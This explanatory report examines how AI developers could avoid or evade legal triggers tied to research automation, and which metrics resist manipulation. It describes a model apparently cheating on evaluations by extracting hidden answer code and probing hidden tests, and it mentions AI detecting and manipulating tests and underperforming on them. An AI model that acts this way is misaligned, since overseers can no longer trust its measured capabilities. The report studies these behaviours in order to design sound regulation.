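# How AI developers could avoid legal triggers based on research automation, and which metrics and rules resist it

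## Research automation triggers and who has proposed them

A research automation trigger is a rule that places duties on an AI developer once AI systems do a set amount of its research or speed that research up by a set amount. The duties might be tighter security, outside audits, reports to a government or a slower pace of development. Several AI companies have put such thresholds into their voluntary safety policies, and since the summer of 2026 researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed public measures that partly overlap with them. If the duties are burdensome, a developer has a reason to stay below the threshold, which it can do by automating less or by arranging its tests, definitions, subsidiaries and schedule so that the same amount of automation produces a lower measurement.

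### What research automation is

Research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development. Most AI research is experimental, and a typical project starts with an idea, such as that a language model will learn faster if its training data come in a different order. Researchers then design an experiment, choosing which model to train, how much data to use and what to compare the model with. To run the experiment, they write code, get time on expensive chips and fix whatever breaks. Then they analyse the results and decide whether the idea deserves a bigger, more expensive trial. AI systems can help at any of these stages, and a company can automate one of them almost completely while people still do the rest.

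OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes five tests of the model's ability to do AI research. In one, the model must track down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another, it gets a single chip and the training code of a small language model, and must cut the time that training takes to reach a set quality. In a third, it has five hours to turn a raw, pretrained model into one that does well on a benchmark, choosing its own data and training method. OpenAI cautions that the small-model training test does not show that a model could design and operate a full-scale training run.

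The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes in an August 2026 report that forecasters usually divide the abilities needed to automate AI research into software engineering and "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth trying. The evidence of rapid progress is clearer for software engineering. On taste, IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

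More automation does not necessarily mean faster progress. If chips or data are the bottleneck, AI could take over most of the coding without the next generation of models arriving any sooner. In August, IFP found limited evidence on this point: Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no speed-up. IFP thinks a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation, but says even full automation might only keep capabilities growing along the current trend. Rules based on AI's share of the work and rules based on the speed of progress could therefore take effect years apart.

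### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts. The metric is the quantity measured. The threshold is the value of the metric, or the described capability, at which the duty begins. The measurer produces the result and could be the company, an auditor or a government agency. The duty is what the developer must then do.

US health insurance law has the same parts. A large employer must offer insurance to staff who average 30 or more hours of work a week, or risk a penalty. The metric is weekly hours, the threshold is 30, the employer's payroll office does the measuring, and the duty is to offer insurance. An employer who schedules everybody for 29 hours obeys the law but leaves the staff without cover. This is avoidance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. An employer who has people work 35 hours but records 29 is breaking the law, which is evasion.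 Both employers' records show 29 hours, as do those of a shop that only ever had 29 hours of work to offer, so figures just under a threshold are poor evidence of motive.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are rewarded or penalised based on it. A call centre that pays staff per completed call will get shorter calls, and the number of calls will stop showing how many customers got help. Something similar could happen to figures on AI research. A developer that now advertises how much of its code AI writes would have a reason to count differently once a high figure brought legal duties.

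### Where the company thresholds stand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI research in their voluntary policies, and each company decides whether its own models have reached them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets the threshold at models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. At that point Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and to publish reports on its safeguards subject to review by at least one outside expert. It also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but declines to commit to them alone, reasoning that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest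 protections set the pace. Anthropic assesses what its models can do in periodic Risk Reports. The higher trend it has measured for the Mythos models is relevant to the second condition, but does not by itself establish a doubling or a plausible link to automation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for what it calls AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, put all three models in that family below High. In September, GPT-6 Astra also fell short of High. It scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which OpenAI placed below its indicative level for High.

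OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. In the passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI describes Astra as the first such model it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

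Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that it had crossed its own threshold instead of avoiding the issue, but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. The episode is useful evidence that a company will sometimes report such a crossing, but weaker evidence of how a company would behave under a burdensome law, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model anyway.

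Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, with separate levels for machine learning research acceleration, where AI substantially speeds up AI progress, and automation, where AI takes over the work of researchers. The company expects the two to appear together, but explains in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that either alone might raise some of the risks. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as "not reached". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the card's latest update to October 13, 2026. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report a crossing before the end of 2027.

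OpenAI's High level describes a model that is a strong assistant to human researchers, while Anthropic's first condition describes one that replaces the whole research staff. The same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, with both companies applying their policies correctly, so these findings can't be used to rank the companies.

### The July 2026 letter and the proposals that followed

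In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

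IFP's August report mostly assesses that letter, which it breaks down into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to "pace" is a good way to deal with them. IFP found empirical support for the first claim. It concluded that the other two are difficult to measure and rest more on qualitative argument, but it could not rule them out. It also objected that "pacing" is vague enough to cover almost any policy, and offered a narrower version.

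IFP's version starts by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them after careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and researchers away from those activities. The company could instead use these resources to spread the benefits of existing AI, by running models for customers and building new applications. It could also use them to make further automation safer, by improving the models themselves or strengthening society's defences, for example in cybersecurity.

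IFP sees a political advantage in this conditional form. People disagree about slowing AI down partly because they make different predictions about how much automation is possible. Those who expect automation to stall can easily accept a high threshold, because they think no company will ever reach it. IFP takes seriously the objections that slower AI research could delay new medicines and economic growth, and that limits on American companies alone could help their Chinese competitors. It replies that paced research might still move much faster than research does today, and that the diverted resources would be put to good use. For the near term, it recommends only preparatory measures, designed to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

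IFP's proposal is still unfinished as a trigger, and it leaves open which activities to cover and whether to define them by their speed or by the kind of capability they produce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US Department of Commerce, would write guidelines that include risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government and companies to consider moving resources, but no move would be automatic. IFP says it is not arguing that present levels of automation justify such a step. Leading developers would be among those advising CAISI, so companies would help choose the thresholds that apply to them.

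IFP wants developers to publish a good deal about how far they have automated their research, but recommends against legally requiring this. A threshold would then depend on figures that companies volunteer and whatever CAISI learns from staff whom IFP would like to place inside the companies.

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), deals with this problem of information. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in August 2026, and Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to the employees' letter. It concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, tests frontier models before release. The director of NIST could sign such an agreement only if it obliges the developer to disclose, on request, information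 about how far AI carried out or assisted the research behind the model. The bill gives three examples of that information:

- a metric on this use of AI that the developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business"
- an estimate of how far AI did the work without human review
- a description of the method behind the estimate.

The testing would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously, and NIST would have to assess trends in that ability.

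The bill sets up monitoring but contains no threshold at which automation would trigger further duties for a developer. Its disclosure terms cover only developers that enter into a testing agreement. A company that does not regularly measure its automation would have no metric to hand over, although the director could still ask it for an estimate. The bill could matter for later triggers because it would give the government a series of figures from before anyone had a legal reason to keep them low.

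### Enacted laws and other bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally, but IFP found that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. It found few such requirements elsewhere in US federal or state law. As of August 2026, companies that published figures on how much of their own research was automated mostly did so voluntarily.

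The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, one of the federal bills IFP reviewed, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. By IFP's account, incidents and the use of frontier models trigger these duties, regardless of how much of the research AI does.

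The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, comes closer to a research automation trigger. It would require reports on models that a company uses only internally, including any model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. That capability would trigger a legal duty, though only to report. Much depends on the word "materially", for which the clause gives no numerical threshold. The word "unprompted" may matter even more, because engineers normally tell a model what to work on. A developer could argue that a model which speeds up research only on instruction falls outside the clause.

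## Why a firm would pay to stay below a threshold

The capability test in the AI Incident Reporting Act would trigger only a duty to report, which a large developer could meet for little more than the salaries of a few staff. Requirements for tighter security, outside audits or a slower research schedule would cost far more. A developer that expects such requirements can compare their cost with the cost of keeping its figures under the threshold.

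### The firm's decision

Let C be the yearly cost of the duties, including any sales that the developer loses through delay. Let d be the yearly cost of lowering the metric. The developer might lower it for real, by having people do work that AI would finish sooner, or only on paper, by arranging its tests and records so that the same research produces a smaller number. If the method is lawful, avoidance pays when

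d < C

A developer that breaks the law by reporting a false figure also risks a penalty, F. If the regulator has a probability p of catching it, the penalty costs p × F on average, and evasion pays when

d + pF < C

The value of d depends on how the firm stays below the threshold. Reorganising research to lower the true figure could occupy many people for months, whereas reporting a false figure only requires keeping the records consistent with it.

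In an invented example, the duties would cost a developer $100 million a year. The developer could lower the metric lawfully for $20 million or falsify it for $2 million, with a one in four chance that the regulator discovers the falsification. The fine in this example is taken from New York's RAISE Act, although that act has no research automation trigger. Under the act's penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The clause covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework.

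| Choice | Expected yearly cost in the example |
|---|---|
| Perform the duties | $100 million |
| Lower the metric lawfully | $20 million |
| Report a false figure, no fine | $2 million |
| Report a false figure, $1 million fine | $2.25 million |
| Report a false figure, $10 million fine | $4.5 million |

The $1 million fine adds only $250,000 to the expected cost of lying. Even if the regulator were certain to catch the developer, lying would cost just $3 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $72 million to make lying more expensive than lawful avoidance, and $392 million to make it more expensive than performing the duties. No fine would affect the choice between the duties and lawful avoidance, because a developer that obeys the letter of the rule never pays it.

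The $10 million in the last row was the maximum fine for a first violation in an earlier version of the act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut it to $1 million and the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The amendment also limited the act's extra obligations to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

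A developer caught lying will probably have to perform the duties anyway, which matters much more than the fine. In the example, a one in four chance of having to spend the $100 million on the duties raises the expected cost of lying to $27.25 million. Lawful avoidance is then the cheapest option, at $20 million, and performing the duties is still by far the most expensive.

### Notches and bunching

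A notch is a threshold at which the total cost of compliance jumps. A firm one unit above it pays the full cost of the duties and could avoid that cost by giving up the one unit. An ordinary income tax creates no such incentive, because someone who earns one dollar over a bracket's limit pays the higher rate on that dollar alone, so earning more never leaves them poorer. If many firms shrink to avoid a notch, their sizes show bunching, which means that unusually many firms are just below the threshold, usually with a gap above it.

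Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts. Mass redundancies also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records from 1995 to 2007 covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France it rose just below 50 employees, peaked at 49 and then dropped sharply. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

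Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of this distortion that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The jump in cost at the fiftieth employee was only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage. Firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 58 employees did better by stopping at 49, while more productive firms grew past the threshold and paid the extra cost.

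Those headcounts came from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee's start date, end date and hours. When they applied the tax form's own definition, the average of four quarter-end headcounts, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their headcount rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Careless bookkeeping would not explain why under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, under-reporting by two among firms with 51, and so on, each time by just enough to reach 49.

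Firms that under-reported their headcount on the tax return faced an expected penalty (pF) close to zero, because a wrong figure there brings no tax penalty, whereas a mistake in the social security records brings heavy fines. The labour code defines a firm's size differently from the tax form, but the legal figure was hard to calculate and nobody published it. Firms still gained from under-reporting because unions and employees relied on the declared headcount. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passed 49.

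Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting explained much, because France threatened it with large fines and prison and had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that hours and investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms were getting more out of a limited staff. But an understated headcount could raise those figures too. In the social security data, Garicano and colleagues saw a weaker jump, while Askenazy and colleagues saw none. The payroll reconstruction is the better evidence on the spike itself, because it applies the tax form's own definition to records that employers can't easily falsify. It suggests that underreported headcounts account for much of the most famous example of firms staying small.

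American banks are a second example. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to stress tests, a cap on debit card fees and other requirements, and those with more than $50 billion to stricter capital and liquidity rules. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, examined about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks between 2001 and 2019. Banks bunched below both thresholds after the act but not before it. They did not bunch below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern.

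Alvero and colleagues used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules, which they treat as a tax that takes a fraction τ of a bank's profits once it crosses the threshold. In their model, a bank shrinks to the threshold whenever doing so would cost it a smaller fraction of its profits than τ. Shrinking costs it a fraction 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bank's preferred size to the threshold.

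That fraction, d, is tiny for a bank that wants to be just above the threshold, and it climbs steeply as the desired size grows, because a bank first sheds the assets on which it earns least. By this formula, a bank that wants $10.5 billion in assets gives up only about 0.1% of its profits by stopping at $10 billion. A bank that wants $15 billion gives up about 6%, and one that wants $20 billion gives up about 15%.

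The estimated tax, τ, was 0.41% at the $10 billion threshold, with another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, they totaled about $4.2 million a year, well below the costs banks had reported. A 0.41% tax is enough to keep banks below $10 billion if they would otherwise have up to about $11 billion in assets, while much larger banks ignore the threshold.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) examines what happened after regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold in 2019 with new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. Bunching below $50 billion faded, and the rate at which banks grew past that size roughly doubled. Bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion, where the additional duties were lighter. Some banks still crossed the new thresholds, including five that crossed $100 billion.

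An older rule produced a similar pattern. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks bunched below a $250 million threshold in the Community Reinvestment Act between 1996 and 2004, but not in the years before a reform introduced the threshold.

A developer slightly above a research automation threshold would be in a similar position to the bank with $10.5 billion. It could give its staff back the few tasks on which AI barely outperforms them and lose very little. Regulators would struggle to detect this statistically, because bunching is visible only among many firms. The Cleveland Fed could not analyse a further threshold at $700 billion because only six banks were near it, and there are about as many frontier AI developers.

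### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia has already lawfully designed AI chips around a regulatory threshold. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with chips that the rule allowed, which Export Compliance Daily identifies as the A800 and H800. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed its China-specific chips around the interconnect limit so that it could comply and still sell advanced chips there.

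In the model, C was the loss of Chinese sales, and d was the cost of the redesign plus any revenue lost because customers would pay less for a slower connection. The bureau believed the new chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". If so, Nvidia had lowered the metric substantially with very little loss of capability.

A year later the bureau dropped interconnect speed from the rule. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its performance score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip also had a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the area of the processing circuits in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 4,700 would need about 794 square millimetres of circuitry to escape the full requirement, and even then the exporter would have to notify the government. The bureau, known as BIS, said the density threshold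 was meant to "preempt future workarounds". The threshold also stopped buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller, equally advanced chips.

Nvidia's conduct was legal, and it sold the redesigned chips openly, so the bureau could detect the adjustment by comparing the chips' published specifications with the rule. A developer's internal research leaves no product for an outsider to measure, so a similar adjustment to a research automation metric could go unnoticed for more than a year.

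### Why the first firm to cross pays most

Competition adds to C, the cost of crossing the threshold. Suppose the duties in the earlier example delay a developer's next model by two months, and customers worth $300 million move to rivals as a result. C rises from $100 million to $400 million. If every rival crossed on the same day and faced the same delay, most of that extra $300 million would disappear. The first developer to cross, likely the one whose research is most automated, therefore faces the highest cost.

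Competition also affects how a developer would lower its metric. Automating less would slow its research and put it behind its rivals, just as complying with the legal duties would. A close race therefore favours changing what the developer counts, which lowers the metric without slowing research.

This pressure can be strong even for a company that chose its own rule. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

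When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the restructuring. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for the most capable models. As an example, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, which described the necessary level of security as "currently not possible". If a company can't perform a duty at all, crossing the threshold means stopping, so C becomes the value of its whole frontier business.

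None of this is evidence that Anthropic manipulated a measurement. It publicly changed a voluntary commitment, whereas a company subject to a law could not change its own obligations. Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. When it was unsure whether models had reached an earlier threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

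### How a weak rule can backfire

Firms can also respond to a rule by leaving the work to somebody else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with three players: a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the creator builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can make it safer.

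In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.49 from the specialist alone, slightly below the product's current 0.50. The creator can then add no safety of its own, because the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. If it does so, the specialist has to supply all 0.49, and the specialist's profit falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The creator's profit rises to 0.245 because it receives half the revenue and spends nothing. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

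A lower requirement can do more damage. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 causes the creator to stop investing, and the product ends up exactly as safe as the rule demands. Below 0.375, the creator would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it invests as before. At 0.50 or above, the rule can't make the product less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever the two companies share the revenue, in any proportion, some requirement just below the unregulated safety level makes the product less safe.

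The same model contains an argument for regulation. If the regulator requires 0.50 from the creator and a total of 1.00 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more without the rule, but neither could trust the other to do so. The rule binds them both, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

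The model is a limited guide to research automation. Its regulator sets a minimum level of safety, whereas a trigger starts new duties once automation passes a set level. Its firms always comply and never misreport, and its costs are simplified. It has only one creator, so it leaves out competition between developers. The incentive for a developer to cut its own effort when a rule binds only its business partner does carry over. A trigger could create that incentive if it covered the companies running automated research but not the developer supplying their models.

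### Reasons to report a high figure

The model so far leaves out the benefits of being above the threshold. A company that sells coding agents can point to their use in its own laboratory as proof that they work. A high figure for automated research also gives investors reason to think the next AI model may arrive sooner, and it attracts researchers who want the best tools. If reporting a lower figure costs a developer $90 million in sales and investment, d in the earlier example rises from $20 million to $110 million, and avoidance no longer pays. A developer might even exaggerate its figure. These incentives don't show that any company has exaggerated, but they mean that regulators can't assume every error will be an underestimate.

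A developer's public claims about automation discourage it from reporting a low figure to regulators only if customers and regulators see the same measure. Otherwise, the developer could advertise the share of its code that AI writes while reporting a low value for a narrower measure of research done without human review, and both figures could be true. If it used one measure for both, a false report to the regulator would contradict its advertising.

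The earlier example also understates the risk of lying because it counts only the statutory fine. Private parties can't sue under the RAISE Act, but investors can sue under securities law if a company misleads them about something important. Customers and staff may also leave. Employees would often know that a figure was false, and many at frontier companies were concerned enough about automated research to sign the July letter. If exposure cost the developer a total of $500 million, the expected cost of lying would be $127 million, more than the $100 million cost of the duties. Staff who might speak up would also raise p.

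These restraints are weaker against lawful avoidance, because an employee who disagrees with a choice of test or definition has no crime to report. They still give a developer a reason to prefer methods it could defend in public.

When the duties are light, a developer will probably be open about its model's capabilities, or even boast about them. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra crossed the High threshold fits this, since crossing it did not stop the release. A developer will probably try to stay below a threshold when the duties are expensive, its rivals do not yet face them and it controls a measurement that outsiders can't check. Outright lying makes sense only where staff are unlikely to talk and the records are easy to alter, as they were on the French tax form.

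How a firm would stay below a threshold also depends on how close it is and how fast it is growing. The banks that Alvero and colleagues studied grew by an average of 7.7% a year, so a bank could stay just below $10 billion for some time at little cost. A developer whose use of AI is growing much faster would soon have to give up valuable automation to stay below a threshold, and doing so would delay the crossing only briefly. It could stay below for longer by changing how its use of AI is measured.

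## Shaping the measurements

A developer that has to report how far AI has automated its research must reduce months of work by people and models to a single figure. The developer or an outside tester must choose the tasks, the baseline, and how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, and must decide which answers count. Most of these choices have more than one defensible option. A developer that keeps picking the option that produces the lower figure can end up below a threshold without recording anything false.

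### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 includes a test called CoBench. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the test as a set of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that the company has already solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it can find. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

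Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably solve. This is reasonable, because a problem that every new model solves doesn't help to tell them apart. But leaving out easy problems lowers the score. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic removed 150 problems, all of which Model 2 can solve, and kept 100. Model 2's score on the full set of 250 would be 85.1%. Anthropic presumably chose its 85% level with the harder set in mind. A law that required "85% on CoBench" without fixing the list of problems would let the developer change the score by editing the list.

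The choice of test also matters. Anthropic also tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on that index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. If so, the broad index understates the ability that a research automation trigger is meant to detect.

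A test also stops showing progress once models score close to 100% on it, because a better model then gets much the same score as its predecessor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls such a benchmark "saturated" and notes that models went from low single digits to saturation in two years on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs. A developer that kept reporting a saturated test could show several years of flat results while its models became far more capable.

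### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts. Under-elicitation means putting in too little effort, so the score understates what the model can do.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a research problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

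1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

A model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts would solve it at least once 67% of the time with five attempts and 89% of the time with ten. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a correct solution, which is often possible when the task is to make a program run faster. A company that gives its models ten attempts in its own research but one in the official test would report a 20% success rate on a task that its models solve 89% of the time in its research.

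Under-elicitation can easily happen by accident. People take months to learn how to get the best from a new model, and a company may have only days to test it before release. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell a rushed test from a deliberately weak one. Models can also underperform on tests without being detected. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

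The car industry has a precedent for behaviour that appears only during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. The evasion lasted for years because regulators relied on a laboratory test that the software could detect. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Similarly, regulators of AI research would need to measure how a company uses its models from day to day, which outsiders can do only with access to the company.

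### Deciding what counts as a success

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, often reports a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different answers.

The model repeatedly cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved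 cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

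The standard method makes sense because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. But it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating attempts as successes is likely to overestimate it. If a trigger were set at 48 hours, the standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below it and both alternatives would put it above. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions testers write can change the score.

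A few decisions had so much influence partly because METR had few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR has since introduced harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

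Even so, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but a legal threshold defined by the time horizon would have required METR to choose one of the three numbers.

### Asking the staff

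When a company's tests are no longer informative, it can ask its researchers what they think of the model. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review of the results provides the best-documented case of how such a measurement can go wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed whether Opus 4.6 was close to fully automating AI research. It compared the model with an entry-level researcher, a much lower standard than replacing the whole research staff. The model saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one internal test suite. Another suite contained scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, though the score did not prove equivalence.

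The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with better tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work), the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low".

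METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, including the survey questions. The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR considered this a significant problem because the answers alone were compatible with any risk from zero to 50%.

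Five of the sixteen participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR thought it inaccurate to count the missing answer as a no. METR's wording was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question.

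Checking surprising answers is normal practice, but here the checks covered only high answers, so no one followed up with employees who had misread the question and answered too low. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

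METR made a smaller criticism, that the survey's wording could nudge staff towards understating the model. The title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and the opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The table with the most important question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to mentioning the survey's purpose, only to this framing. The most important question also specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

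The choice of participants also affects the result. Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. Participants estimated that AI had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which Anthropic described as more modest than in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. A developer could defend either sample, so if a trigger depended on the median answer, the developer could get a lower figure by surveying fewer heavy users.

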